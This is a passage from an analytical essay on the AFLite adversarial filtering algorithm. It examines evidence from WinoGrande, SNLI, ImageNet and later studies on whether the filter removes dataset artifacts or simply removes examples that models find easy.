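The word-based filter scores each word by how strongly it is associated with option 1 being correct, adds up the scores in each sentence, and keeps only the twin pairs whose totals are close. Twins share most of their words, so the difference between their totals depends on the few words that change. The filter's failure supports the view that the pattern in WinoGrande lies in combinations of words.

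If both histograms were bell curves of equal width, a divergence of 2.53 (using natural logarithms) would put their centers about 2.2 standard deviations apart, and a cut halfway between them would sort about 87% of questions correctly. At a divergence of 0.12, the centers would be half a standard deviation apart, and the cut would sort about 60% correctly. The real histograms have clumps, so these figures are only a rough guide.

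Sakaguchi and colleagues measured the drop from 2.53 to 0.12 on the same RoBERTa embeddings that AFLite used for filtering, so a large drop was almost guaranteed. It confirms that the algorithm ran as intended, but not that the answers became harder to separate in another model's embeddings or that the separation that disappeared came from artifacts.

### What people and models scored in 2019

The test scores are better evidence, because the models in the table were free to learn new embeddings.

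| Who answered | Training questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote of three | none | 94.0% |
| RoBERTa | full set, about 40,400 | 79.1% |
| RoBERTa | 10,234 from the full set | 74.7% |
| RoBERTa | about 800 from the full set | 59.4% |
| BERT | full set | 64.9% |
| RoBERTa or BERT, given only the words near the blank | full set | close to 50% |
| RoBERTa or BERT | the 9,248 retained questions | about 50% |

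People found the filtered questions easy, so AFLite had not simply selected confusing ones. The best model, RoBERTa, scored 15 points below people. RoBERTa was also the adversary model in the filtering, which may have lowered its score unfairly, a problem that Phang and colleagues examine. Earlier Winograd-style datasets had about 800 training questions or fewer, and models scored around 90% on most of them. When trained on about 800 WinoGrande questions, RoBERTa reached only 59%. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that it would need more than 118,000 training questions to match people, though a larger model later reached 91.2%.

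The local-context models in the table are partial-input baselines. They receive the sentence from two words before the blank onward, usually without the part that describes the two options. Their failure suggests that few answers can be guessed from the end of the sentence alone. *Back to Square One* found much the same with a RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande. With the two candidates deleted from each question, the model scored 53% on WinoGrande and 61% on the original challenge. With only the part of the sentence containing the pronoun or blank, it scored 53% and 65%. By this measure, WinoGrande, which was written by crowd workers and filtered by an algorithm, is a cleaner test than the original challenge, which was written by experts.

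The human checks may have done more than AFLite to remove word associations from WinoGrande, though *Back to Square One* assumes that AFLite was responsible. In their earlier draft, Sakaguchi and colleagues trained local-context versions of BERT on either filtered or randomly chosen questions. Both models did almost equally badly on the filtered test, at 55.4% and 54.1%, so Sakaguchi and colleagues concluded that the checkers had already removed the associations. None of these experiments tested a partial-input model on the questions that AFLite removed, which would have been the most direct way to find out which step mattered more.

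After training on the full WinoGrande training set, RoBERTa set records on five related benchmarks, including a score of 90.1% on the original Winograd Schema Challenge. Sakaguchi and colleagues were wary of these gains, which might mean that RoBERTa learned some common sense from WinoGrande or that the older benchmarks share some of its artifacts.

### Why did the retained questions teach the models nothing?

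The last row of the table comes from a footnote. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on the 9,248 retained questions, both models scored at chance. RoBERTa reached 74.7% after training on 10,234 questions from the unfiltered set, and it scored higher after training on 800 unfiltered questions than on all 9,248 retained ones.

All the models were tested on filtered questions. If the sample of 10,234 was random, AFLite had retained only about 2,300 of its questions and removed the other 7,900. So training on the removed questions helped RoBERTa answer questions that had survived the filter. This counts somewhat against the idea that the removed questions were solvable only through artifacts that the test no longer contains. The scores are consistent with two explanations. Many of the removed questions may also have required the real skill, and AFLite discarded them because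 they were easy for RoBERTa. Or the test may still contain artifacts that are too weak for a linear classifier to detect but strong enough for a fully trained network to learn from 10,000 examples.

The filter may have had little to do with BERT's failure to learn from the retained questions. *Back to Square One* trained BERT on unfiltered WinoGrande questions and got 51% with 10,000 of them and 55% with 16,000. BERT would probably have stayed near chance after training on any 9,248 questions, so the contrast depends on RoBERTa's results.

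RoBERTa's failure could be partly due to chance. Training large networks on a few thousand examples is unreliable, and the same study's RoBERTa models averaged 60% with 6,000 unfiltered questions, 50% with 8,000 and 63% with 10,000. More data should not make a model worse, so training seems to have failed at 8,000, and something similar may have happened with the 9,248 questions. Sakaguchi and colleagues tried several training settings and random seeds in their main experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the footnote doesn't list the result of each attempt.

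Mislabeled questions are another possible obstacle to learning from the retained set, but they must be far too rare to prevent it. AFLite does tend to keep them, because classifiers tend to be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. If 5% of the 47,000 questions had wrong answers and all of these survived, they would make up 19% of the retained set. But people agreed with the key 94.0% of the time on the retained test questions.

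A more likely explanation is that networks need some easy examples to start learning. Fine-tuning changes a network in many small steps, each in whatever direction reduces its current errors, and easy examples make that direction clear. AFLite removes the examples that are easiest for RoBERTa. The remaining ones may give the early steps almost no clear direction, even if the network could learn plenty from them later.

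The earlier draft contains some evidence for this, although Sakaguchi and colleagues did not present it that way. In that draft, BERT scored 52.3% after training directly on a larger filtered version of WinoGrande with 25,680 questions. It scored 61.6% when it trained first on DPR, a collection of about 1,900 easier pronoun problems written by undergraduates, and then on WinoGrande. The draft implies that both models used the filtered training questions. DPR alone is unlikely to explain the gain, since a BERT model trained only on DPR did no better than chance on the final WinoGrande. The filtered questions seem to have become useful once the model had learned the basics elsewhere. A simple test of this explanation would be to repeat the footnote's experiment with RoBERTa after first training it on a few hundred easy questions.

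### Broken twins

AFLite scores every question separately, so it can delete one twin and keep the other. If the classifiers rely on a clue in the words that two twins share, they will get one twin right and the other wrong, and AFLite will tend to remove the one they get right. Levesque paired the questions so that every such clue was right exactly half the time and therefore useless. Removing one twin undoes this balance, which was the most careful part of his design.

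Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the retained questions had no twin, but Kocijan and colleagues recounted and found 56%. *Back to Square One* supports the higher figure, since it found that only 568 of the 1,267 questions in the development set came in pairs, which leaves 55% without a twin. AFLite tended to keep or remove both twins, presumably because they are nearly the same sentence. It kept about 26% of the questions it processed, so if it had filtered each twin independently, about 74% of the retained questions would have had no twin.

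The lone questions, those without a twin, appear to be easier. The RoBERTa model in *Back to Square One* got 78.3% of all development questions right but only 71.5% of those in pairs, which implies about 84% on the lone questions. *Back to Square One* suggests that the lone questions may contain artifacts. If so, filtering one question at a time left in some clues that keeping the pairs together would have neutralized.

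Pairs also allow stricter grading, in which a model gets a point only if it answers both twins correctly. Someone guessing would then score 25% instead of 50%, and a model that relies on a clue in the shared words would score zero. Under this rule, RoBERTa's score on the paired questions fell from 71.5% to 58.5%. Because AFLite broke up pairs, fewer than half of the development questions can be graded this way. AFLite could have avoided the problem by removing or keeping each pair as a unit, but it would then have deleted some good questions along with their predictable twins.

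Kocijan and colleagues also argue that many of the retained questions were never Winograd schemas. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin as bipolar and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves. "Nerves" goes with "anxiety" in ordinary text, so word association is enough to answer it. Another asks whether square tablecloths can't cover round tables because the tables or the tablecloths were square, which the sentence has already stated. A third, about two men who choose a knife over a gun for a duel because it "could partially injure them", is hard to make sense of. Kocijan and colleagues give no count of such questions, and a few bad ones are to be expected among 12,000.

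AFLite was unlikely to catch the question about nerves, because its classifiers learn from patterns that recur across thousands of questions, and the link between anxiety and nerves may matter in only one. Sakaguchi and colleagues had asked three human checkers to reject questions that could be answered by association, so catching this one was their job.

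## How far do scores fall on filtered data, and does training on it help?

AFLite is hard to test on WinoGrande because nobody knows which of its questions contain artifacts. Le Bras and colleagues therefore began their 2020 experiments with synthetic data in which they had planted artifacts themselves. They then filtered four established benchmarks, SNLI, MultiNLI, QNLI and ImageNet. They concluded that models score much lower on the filtered benchmarks, which suggests that the original scores were inflated. They also concluded that models trained on filtered data do better on tests from other sources.

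### Circles with planted giveaways

Each artificial example is a point on a plane. One class forms a disc and the other forms a ring around it. No straight line can separate the two, so logistic regression can't do the task. A support vector machine (SVM) with a radial basis function kernel can do it, because this standard classifier draws curved boundaries.

Le Bras and colleagues then gave every point extra numbers besides its two coordinates. For 75% of the points in each class, they drew these from a bell curve specific to that class, so the numbers partly indicated the class. The other 25% got random noise. If the class-specific numbers had identified the class perfectly, logistic regression could have got 75% of the points right, guessed on the rest and scored 87.5%. They were noisier than that, but they still made the task look largely solvable with a linear boundary. The table gives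 the average accuracy over ten runs for four versions of the data. A larger separation means a wider gap between the classes.

| Separation | Logistic regression, before | after AFLite | Curved SVM, before | after AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 83.5% | 50.7% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
| 0.7 | 74.3% | 52.4% | 89.9% | 82.5% |
| 0.6 | 74.3% | 53.1% | 87.6% | 77.8% |
| 0.4 | 75.4% | 53.4% | 83.8% | 70.7% |

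Filtering reduced logistic regression's accuracy to little better than chance, while the SVM kept most of its accuracy. The SVM lost 6 points at the widest separation between the circles and 13 at the narrowest. It had also been using the hints, and it relied on them more when the circles were hard to tell apart.

In the version with the widest separation, Le Bras and colleagues also flipped the labels of some points that carried hints, and AFLite removed most of those points. AFLite usually keeps mislabeled examples, but it would remove these if the hints matched the flipped labels, because the classifiers would then predict those labels and be counted as correct.

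This is the ideal case for AFLite, because a linear classifier cannot do the real task and can predict a point reliably only by using the hint. On real benchmarks, a linear classifier may be able to do some of the real task. For SNLI, the embeddings came from RoBERTa's last layer before its output, after fine-tuning on the warm-up sample. RoBERTa's own output step is a linear classifier over the same embeddings, so AFLite's classifiers could do whatever part of the real task RoBERTa had learned from that sample, as well as use any shortcuts.

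Even with circles, the filter can remove much more than the giveaways. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) made a similar dataset of 10,000 points and biased 20% of them by bunching one class on the right and the other on the left. They then used AFLite to cut the dataset to 1,000 points. It removed all of the biased points, but there were only about 2,000 of them, so at least 7,000 of the 9,000 deleted points had no giveaway. A classifier trained on the remaining points did worse on unbiased data than one trained on everything, but this means little because the classifier was linear and could not have learned circles from any sample.

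### Thirty points off SNLI

For the real benchmarks, Le Bras and colleagues filtered both the training and test data, then compared the scores of models trained and tested on the filtered data with those of models trained and tested on the original data. For SNLI and ImageNet, they also trained models on a random subset the same size as the filtered training set, to see how much of the drop came from having fewer examples.

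| Benchmark | Model | Original data | Random subset of equal size | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| SNLI | BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 90.3% | not reported | 66.2% |
| QNLI | RoBERTa | 93.7% | not reported | 77.7% |
| ImageNet | EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 78.8% | 63.5% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 80.6% | 71.0% | 53.3% |

(The 2020 paper's own table has the MultiNLI and QNLI labels the wrong way round, but its text gives 66.2% for MultiNLI and 77.7% for QNLI. The scores on the original data confirm this. *Dataset Cartography* (2020), a study of which training examples matter most, reports 90.2% for RoBERTa on MultiNLI and 93.7% on QNLI.)

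The size of the training set explains only a small part of the drop. RoBERTa lost 4 points on SNLI when it trained on 92,000 random examples instead of 550,000, and another 26 when AFLite chose the 92,000. MultiNLI and QNLI lack this random-subset comparison, but that probably matters little, since *Dataset Cartography* found that training on a random third of either dataset lowered RoBERTa's score by a point or less. ImageNet is less redundant, and EfficientNet-B7 lost about 6 points with the random subset and 15 more with the filtered one.

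The drop also doesn't depend entirely on filtering with RoBERTa's own embeddings. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered SNLI using embeddings from ESIM, a much weaker inference network from 2016. RoBERTa scored 78.9% on that version, almost 14 points below its original score. When the embeddings came from BERT, RoBERTa scored 71.4%.

### How much of the drop is selection?

The random subset controls for the amount of data, but not for how AFLite selects it. Removing questions whose answers a model can easily predict will lower that model's score even on a flawless benchmark, because the removed questions are mostly ones it answers correctly.

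We can estimate how large this effect could be on SNLI. AFLite kept 92,000 of the roughly 495,000 examples it processed, or 186 in every 1,000. RoBERTa gets 74 in every 1,000 of the original examples wrong. If the test data shrank in the same proportion and all 74 errors survived, RoBERTa would get 112 of the remaining 186 examples right, a score of 60%, with no change to the model. Its actual score was 62.6%.

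This calculation is a limiting case. Some of RoBERTa's errors must have been among the removed examples, and the model that scored 62.6% was trained on filtered data, which could also have lowered its score. But by this calculation, selection alone could produce a drop of about 30 points, so the drop doesn't establish that 30 points of the original score came from artifacts.

Phang and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of the test data alone, because they left the training data unfiltered. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI before filtering, but none scored above 45% when the adversary model was a large version of DeBERTa, a stronger network than RoBERTa. Filtering the test data is enough to bring scores close to chance, even when the training data still contains all the easy examples.

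When Le Bras and colleagues cut SNLI to the same size, 92,000 examples, in a single pass with one model, RoBERTa scored 72.1%. Beyond the effect of the smaller dataset, this simpler filter lowered the score by 16 points, compared with 26 for AFLite. They concluded that the full procedure is more effective, which is fair if the aim is to minimize predictability. But the experiment changed both the number of models and the number of rounds, so it doesn't show which caused the larger drop. It also treats a lower score as evidence of a better filter, which is right only if the examples that only AFLite removed were flawed.

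### What can a model still get from half the input?

Partial-input baselines are a more direct test. Le Bras and colleagues trained hypothesis-only models on SNLI before and after filtering. They also trained a simpler classifier that uses only the association between single words and labels.

| SNLI model | Original data | Random subset | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
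| BERT, hypothesis only | 71.5% | 70.1% | 48.4% |
| Word associations | 54.5% | 52.0% | 41.9% |

AFLite clearly removed much of the information about the label that the hypothesis alone reveals, even though the algorithm isn't designed to target the hypothesis. This is the best evidence from the real benchmarks that AFLite finds artifacts.

It's less clear how well the hypothesis alone still predicts the label after filtering. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports 61.6% for a small hypothesis-only model on the original SNLI data. It compares this with a baseline of 33.3% for always choosing one label, since the three labels are almost equally common. If that baseline still applied after filtering, RoBERTa would still score 15 points above it using only the hypothesis.

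But filtering changed the balance of the labels. Le Bras and colleagues mention that the filtered data has many more neutral examples than contradictions, which is plausible because words like "nobody" and "sleeping" make contradictions easy to spot. They don't give the counts. If 48% of the filtered examples were neutral, a model could match RoBERTa's 48.5% by answering "neutral" every time, without reading even the hypothesis. The share is unlikely to be higher than that, since a trained model would normally learn to do at least this well. The remaining giveaway in the hypothesis is therefore worth somewhere between nothing and 15 points, and changed label balance could explain all of it. (The 41.9% for word associations does not settle the matter, because the measure it uses, pointwise mutual information, discounts how common each label is.)

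Filtering lowered partial-input scores unevenly on the other two language benchmarks. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa's score with only the hypothesis fell from 60.3% to 44.4%. QNLI has two labels, and its partial input is the sentence that may contain the answer. RoBERTa's score with that sentence alone fell only from 63.9% to 59.4%. With the full input, it lost 16 points on QNLI, so most of that drop had little to do with labels that can be predicted from the sentence alone.

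Namjoo and colleagues found that AFLite also left some artifacts in TruthfulQA. After AFLite had reduced the benchmark to 476 questions, six surface features that it had not used for filtering still separated true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.603, down from 0.715 before filtering (0.5 is chance).

On SNLI, seeing the premise as well as the hypothesis added 20.6 points to RoBERTa's score before filtering but only 14.1 points after. If AFLite had removed only examples that can be answered from the hypothesis alone, the gain should have grown, because the remaining examples would be the ones that need the premise. AFLite must therefore have also removed many examples that a model can answer only by using both sentences. Le Bras and colleagues take the larger drop for full-input models as a sign that AFLite catches a wider class of artifacts than hypothesis-only models can detect.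 Some artifacts do involve both sentences, such as a large overlap in their words. The same pattern would appear, though, if AFLite had deleted many sound examples that RoBERTa found easy. People also scored lower on filtered SNLI, at 77.8% compared with 88.1% before filtering.

### Does training on filtered data help elsewhere?

If artifacts in the training data make it harder for a model to learn the skill, removing them should raise its scores on questions from other sources, even though fewer examples remain. To test this, Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all of SNLI, on a less heavily filtered version with 182,000 examples, and on 182,000 examples chosen at random. They trained each model five times from different random starting points and evaluated it on three out-of-distribution tests without further training.

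HANS consists of sentence pairs designed to catch models that treat shared words as a sign of entailment, and it covers three versions of this shortcut. In the lexical overlap version, the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. For example, "the judge was thanked by the lawyer" does not entail "the judge thanked the lawyer". In the subsequence version, the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise, such as "the pilot laughed" from "the singer near the pilot laughed". In the constituent version, it is a complete clause, such as "the guard slept" from "if the guard slept, the thief escaped". NLI Diagnostics is a set of handwritten examples sorted by the kind of reasoning they need. The stress tests target known weaknesses of inference models, including sensitivity to irrelevant text and typing errors.

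| Test | All of SNLI | Random 182,000 | Filtered 182,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS: lexical overlap | 88.4 ± 2.2 | 56.6 ± 14.7 | 94.1 ± 3.5 |
| HANS: subsequence | 28.2 ± 3.4 | 19.6 ± 5.6 | 46.3 ± 6.0 |
| HANS: constituent | 21.7 ± 7.1 | 13.8 ± 2.9 | 38.5 ± 15.2 |
| Diagnostics: knowledge | 51.8 ± 1.6 | 56.4 ± 0.8 | 53.9 ± 1.6 |
| Diagnostics: logic | 57.8 ± 1.7 | 53.9 ± 1.5 | 58.7 ± 1.2 |
| Diagnostics: who did what to whom | 72.6 ± 1.3 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 0.9 |
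| Diagnostics: word meaning | 65.7 ± 1.9 | 65.6 ± 1.1 | 66.5 ± 1.7 |
| Stress: competence | 77.9 ± 2.5 | 68.4 ± 3.0 | 79.1 ± 1.0 |
| Stress: distraction | 73.5 ± 2.9 | 73.0 ± 3.0 | 72.0 ± 1.8 |
| Stress: noise | 79.8 ± 0.8 | 78.6 ± 0.4 | 79.5 ± 0.4 |

The figures are percentages, and the number after each ± is the standard deviation over the five runs.

The gains on HANS are large, which makes sense because HANS tests whether a model assumes that shared words mean entailment. According to Le Bras and colleagues, the examples that AFLite removed from SNLI had more words in common between premise and hypothesis than those it kept. In one removed pair, the premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is "A man smiles." A model trained on fewer such pairs is less likely to learn to treat shared words as a sign of entailment.

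The result is weaker because HANS scores vary a lot between runs and there were only five runs. The variation is especially large on the constituent items, where the standard deviation for filtered data is almost as large as the gain over the full dataset, so that gain could be much smaller than it looks. The gain on the subsequence items is more reliable.

The more serious problem is that the HANS scores cover only pairs in which the premise does not entail the hypothesis, so a model that never answered "entailment" would get 100%. AFLite also changes how common each label is in the training data, which may have made the filtered model less likely to answer "entailment" in general. That would raise these scores even if the model handled sentence structure no better. Scores on the HANS pairs that are entailments would have shown whether this happened, but the paper doesn't include them. Even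 with this possible advantage, the filtered model got most of the subsequence and constituent items wrong.

Outside HANS, filtering made little difference. Le Bras and colleagues write that the filtered models match or beat the full-data models on these tests, within the standard deviations. But on the items about who did what to whom, the filtered model was 2.7 points worse, and the ranges don't overlap. On the knowledge items, the random subset did best, ahead of the full dataset that contains it. This may be due to chance in those five runs. In *Dataset Cartography*, RoBERTa scored lower on the same category after training on a random third of SNLI (50.7%) than after training on all of it (52.1%).

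The remaining language test was Adversarial NLI. In three rounds of increasing difficulty, people wrote its hypotheses while testing them against a model, looking for ones the model would get wrong. Here the models trained first on SNLI and then on each round's own training data. Starting from filtered SNLI instead of all of SNLI raised RoBERTa's score from 58.5% to 65.1% in the first round, from 48.3% to 49.1% in the second and from 50.1% to 52.8% in the third. Le Bras and colleagues ran this experiment only once per setting and without a random subset for comparison, so the two smaller gains could easily be noise.

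### Pictures that fool image classifiers

Image classifiers trained on filtered data did worse than those trained on the full dataset, but better than those trained on a random sample of the same size. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photos that ordinary classifiers do very badly on, EfficientNet-B7 scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet, 10.4% after training on the filtered images, and 8.5% after training on the random sample. The smaller EfficientNet-B5 scored 16.5%, 7.2% and 5.9%, respectively.

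Le Bras and colleagues report this as a gain of up to 2 points, which is correct relative to the random sample. If someone can train on only a fixed number of images, AFLite's selection may be slightly better than a random one. But for someone who can train on all of ImageNet, filtering it first would halve the model's accuracy on ImageNet-A. In the paper's introduction, Le Bras and colleagues claim that training on filtered data generalizes substantially better than training on the original data, and they cite the image experiments in support, but the results of those experiments contradict the claim.

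"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" attributes the difference between language and images partly to the lack of a pretrained image model comparable to RoBERTa. ImageNet also has 1,000 categories, so removing more than half of it leaves few examples of each.

### Later attempts to train on filtered data

No published study seems to have repeated the 2020 experiments with large language models. Phang and colleagues used stronger models in 2021 but didn't filter the training data, and Namjoo and colleagues used AFLite in 2026 only to clean an existing test. Others have filtered training data with AFLite, but their models were about the same size as those in the original experiments.

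Gokhale and colleagues compared it with other ways of changing the training data, on three tasks. For inference, they report that filtering gave the best out-of-distribution scores of all the methods. This is not a replication, however, because 19 of their 20 scores for the original and filtered data are identical to those of Le Bras and colleagues. Their other two tasks do provide new evidence, and filtering hurt on both:

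| Task | Test source | Original data | Filtered to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a passage | Same as training | 63.8% | 49.6% |
| Answering questions from a passage | Six other datasets, average | 32.9% | 21.4% |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | Same as training | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Recognizing digits | Three other datasets, average | 46.0% | 33.7% |

The question-answering result is weak evidence about AFLite. AFLite works on fixed choices, so Gokhale and colleagues replaced it with a single pass that removed questions a model could answer from the passage without seeing the question. They also didn't compare the filtered data with a random subset of equal size for this task, and losing 90% of the data would have hurt performance anyway. They did make that comparison for digits, at sizes from 10% to 100% of the data, and models trained on random subsets generalized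 better than those trained on AFLite's subsets.

Gokhale and colleagues also tested the SNLI models on automatically altered test sentences, for example with characters swapped or similar words substituted. Average accuracy over six kinds of alteration was 79.7% for the model trained on all of SNLI and 64.3% for the one trained on filtered data. The details suggest that the filtered model was much less accurate on ordinary SNLI but no more sensitive to the alterations, although the paper concludes that filtering makes models less robust. The mildest alteration barely affected the ordinary model, which scored 89.6% without it and 89.4% with it. The filtered model scored 72.3% on the same altered sentences, so it was probably about 17 points worse to begin with. Swapping characters lowered accuracy by a further 8 points for the ordinary model and 7 for the filtered one.

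Weakening an artifact in the data does not guarantee that a model will rely on it less. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) used AFLite to reduce a set of 86,000 tweets to a third of its size. They kept the proportions of toxic and harmless tweets the same, which avoids the problem with label balance in SNLI. The correlation between swearing and the "toxic" label fell from 0.67 to 0.60. Yet RoBERTa trained on the filtered tweets wrongly flagged 68.0% of the harmless tweets containing swear words, compared with 64.7% when trained on all the tweets and 67.2% when trained on a random third.

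The results were similar for African American English, which the original labels also associated with toxicity. Filtering weakened the correlation from 0.41 to 0.36, but RoBERTa flagged 16.8% of harmless tweets in that dialect whether or not its training data was filtered. Filtering did bring one modest improvement, on separate tweets from people who had stated their race. The gap between how often the model flagged Black and white authors narrowed from 5.4 points to 4.3, though training on a random third of the data also narrowed it, to 5.0. Zhou and colleagues point out that these associations come partly from society and not just from how the dataset was built, so they may be harder to filter out than the habits of SNLI's writers.

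*Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (2023) applied AFLite to two datasets about the order of events, TORQUE and MATRES. It also reported scores separately for examples that go against the usual pattern, such as a text that mentions the later event first. A model that relies less on the pattern should do better on these. On TORQUE, filtering barely changed the overall F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false answers (75.7 to 75.8), but the average on the unusual examples fell from 73.6 to 72.3. On MATRES, a version of F1 that weights each label equally fell from 44.9 to 43.4 overall and rose from 31.8 to 32.7 on the unusual examples. These differences are small, and the study tested a weaker procedure than the 2020 one, with only one round of filtering and embeddings from a network that had not been fine-tuned.

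The most favorable later result comes from *Dataset Cartography*, which trained RoBERTa on different thirds of WinoGrande's unfiltered training set. The model scored 76.8% on WinoGrande's development questions when trained on the third that AFLite selected, 73.3% when trained on a random third, and 79.7% when trained on the full set. On the original Winograd Schema Challenge, it scored 86.6% with AFLite's third, 85.6% with the random third, and 86.0% with the full set, so AFLite's advantage over the full set was about two questions.

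A different selection method did better. It kept the "ambiguous" examples, those for which RoBERTa's confidence in the correct answer varied most during training. Training on the most ambiguous third gave 78.7% on WinoGrande and 87.6% on the Winograd Schema Challenge. But when trained on only the most ambiguous 17%, RoBERTa scored at chance, even after several restarts, though it could still learn from random subsets of that size. After a tenth of the ambiguous examples were replaced with ones RoBERTa found easy, it learned again and scored higher on WinoGrande's development questions than it did when trained on the random subset.

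This supports the idea that RoBERTa learned nothing from WinoGrande's 9,248 retained questions because too few of them were easy. It also suggests that a filter meant to produce training data should leave in some predictable examples. It is unclear how many, since scores fell again when the researchers added too many. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, the mixed sets never did better than random ones.

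## Does AFLite remove artifacts or merely easy examples?

AFLite measures how well linear classifiers can predict an example's answer from its embedding. Calling the removed examples artifacts requires a further argument, roughly that linear classifiers are too simple to do the real task, so something else must have given the answer away. Sakaguchi and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they treat the disappearance of WinoGrande's clumps as evidence that AFLite had reduced spurious correlations. They ask whether the bias it found was really spurious, but answer only with the hand-picked pairs about the monkey and the climbers.

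AFLite establishes the first premise by testing its classifiers on unseen examples, but it doesn't test the second, that linear classifiers can't do the real task.

### What a simple classifier can do with a good embedding

The second premise was true of the artificial circles. But suppose a network had computed each point's distance from the center and included it in the embedding. A single cutoff on that distance would then separate the two classes. The linear classifiers, though no more complex than before, would be right about nearly every point, and AFLite would start deleting points that had no giveaway.

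RoBERTa's embeddings raise the same problem, since its own output layer is a linear classifier over them. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 88.3% after training on 92,000 random examples, about as well as people do. The warm-up model, trained on about 55,000 examples, probably did nearly as well. About 18 points of the 88.3% came from seeing the premise as well as the hypothesis, and some of them probably reflected real inference.

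The assumption that a model learns mostly shortcuts from a small warm-up sample is more plausible for WinoGrande, because RoBERTa learns little from 5,000 questions. It becomes less plausible as models improve. If a network can already do a task before fine-tuning, its embeddings will reflect that skill, however small the sample. A perfect model's embeddings would encode every correct answer, so AFLite could not distinguish sound questions from flawed ones.

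### An invented benchmark

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions. Artifacts give away the answers to 300 of them. Another 500 have no artifact, but the adversary model can answer them without one. A further 150 are sound but too hard for the model, and the last 50 are mislabeled. The table compares an ideal filter, which removes only the questions with artifacts, with one that removes every question whose answer the adversary model can predict. For simplicity, we assume the model gets all the hard and mislabeled questions wrong.

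| | Before filtering | Ideal filter | Filter by predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer given away by an artifact | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved by real skill | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Hard but sound | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Mislabeled | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mislabeled share | 5% | 7% | 25% |
| Score of the adversary model | 80% | 71% | 0% |
| Score of a perfect solver | 95% | 93% | 75% |

The ideal filter lowers the adversary model's score by 9 points, the part that came from artifacts. Filtering by predictability lowers it by 80 points and prevents even a perfect solver from scoring above 75%. Yet representation bias, which AFLite tries to minimize, is lower when filtering by predictability, because the measure treats correct predictions the same whether they come from artifacts or skill.

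Real filtering is less extreme, since AFLite stops at a threshold and its scores are noisy. It also removes some mislabeled examples, as it did most of the flipped points in the circles experiment. But there is good evidence that label errors are concentrated among the examples models find hard. *Dataset Cartography* calls an example "hard to learn" if RoBERTa gives the official answer a low probability throughout training, and reports that such examples are often mislabeled. In one from WinoGrande's unfiltered training set, Jason got into a deep financial hole, unlike Joel, because one of them managed money poorly, and the official answer is Joel instead of Jason. In another, Amy's handwriting is meticulous and Cynthia's is sloppy, but the official answer is that Amy is the careless one.

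*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) reports the same for SNLI's test set, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The hard-to-learn examples were often mislabeled, and their inputs gave the model the least usable information about the official label. Neither study measured AFLite's predictability scores, but an example that RoBERTa gets wrong throughout training is unlikely to have a high score.

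### People's scores fell too

Human performance on SNLI changed after AFLite filtering. It should have stayed the same if AFLite had removed examples only because of artifacts and those artifacts were unrelated to difficulty. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI with three adversary models. The weakest was ESIM, a 2016 inference network that used GloVe, an older set of single-word embeddings.

| Adversary model | People | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | Gain from seeing the premise |
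|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 88.1% | 92.6% | 72.0% | 20.6 |
| ESIM with GloVe | 82.3% | 78.9% | 53.6% | 25.3 |
| BERT | 80.3% | 71.4% | 49.5% | 21.9 |
| RoBERTa | 77.8% | 62.6% | 48.5% | 14.1 |

The human scores come from the five labels that people gave each validation example when SNLI was built, not from new answers to the filtered questions. They measure how often one person's label matched the official one. A lower score could mean that the retained examples are harder, that more of them are mislabeled, or that people disagree about them.

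These scores allow a rough check on the invented benchmark. About 11.9% of labels differed from the official SNLI label before filtering, and 22.2% did afterwards, 1.9 times the earlier rate. In the invented benchmark, the share of mislabeled questions rose fivefold. Filtering therefore concentrated problem examples much less in SNLI than in the invented case, and label errors are unlikely to explain most of RoBERTa's 30-point drop.

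Le Bras and colleagues describe the filtered dataset as somewhat harder for people, but much less so than for any model. That difference is weaker evidence that AFLite removes artifacts than it seems. They filtered against RoBERTa, so the remaining examples were bound to include a higher share of RoBERTa's mistakes. The share of people's mistakes would rise only if people and RoBERTa struggle with the same examples. People's scores might also have fallen under a filter that removed only artifacts, because examples with artifacts can be easy for people too. For instance, if a writer contradicts a caption by saying that everyone is asleep, the wording gives models clues to the label, and the contradiction is also clear to people.

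Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that removing spurious correlations could also remove "genuinely easy examples", and that this might be a limitation of any model-based filter.

### Would a weaker adversary model be better?

The second premise is more plausible if the adversary model is bad at the task. Le Bras and colleagues point out that such a model can still produce a challenging dataset, since filtering with ESIM and GloVe lowered RoBERTa's score by 13.7 points, to 78.9%. As before, selection alone could explain a drop of this size. The filter kept about 279 of every 1,000 examples, and RoBERTa had originally gotten 74 of every 1,000 wrong. If the filter had kept all 74, RoBERTa would have scored 73%, even lower than 78.9%.

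The hypothesis-only scores better support the weaker filter. It lowered RoBERTa's score without the premise by 18.4 points, more than three quarters of the strongest filter's 23.5-point reduction. The classifier based on word associations did about equally badly after all three filters, scoring 41% to 42%. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa as the adversary lowered the hypothesis-only score by only one more point, but it lowered RoBERTa's full score by a further 8.8 points and people's by a further 2.5.

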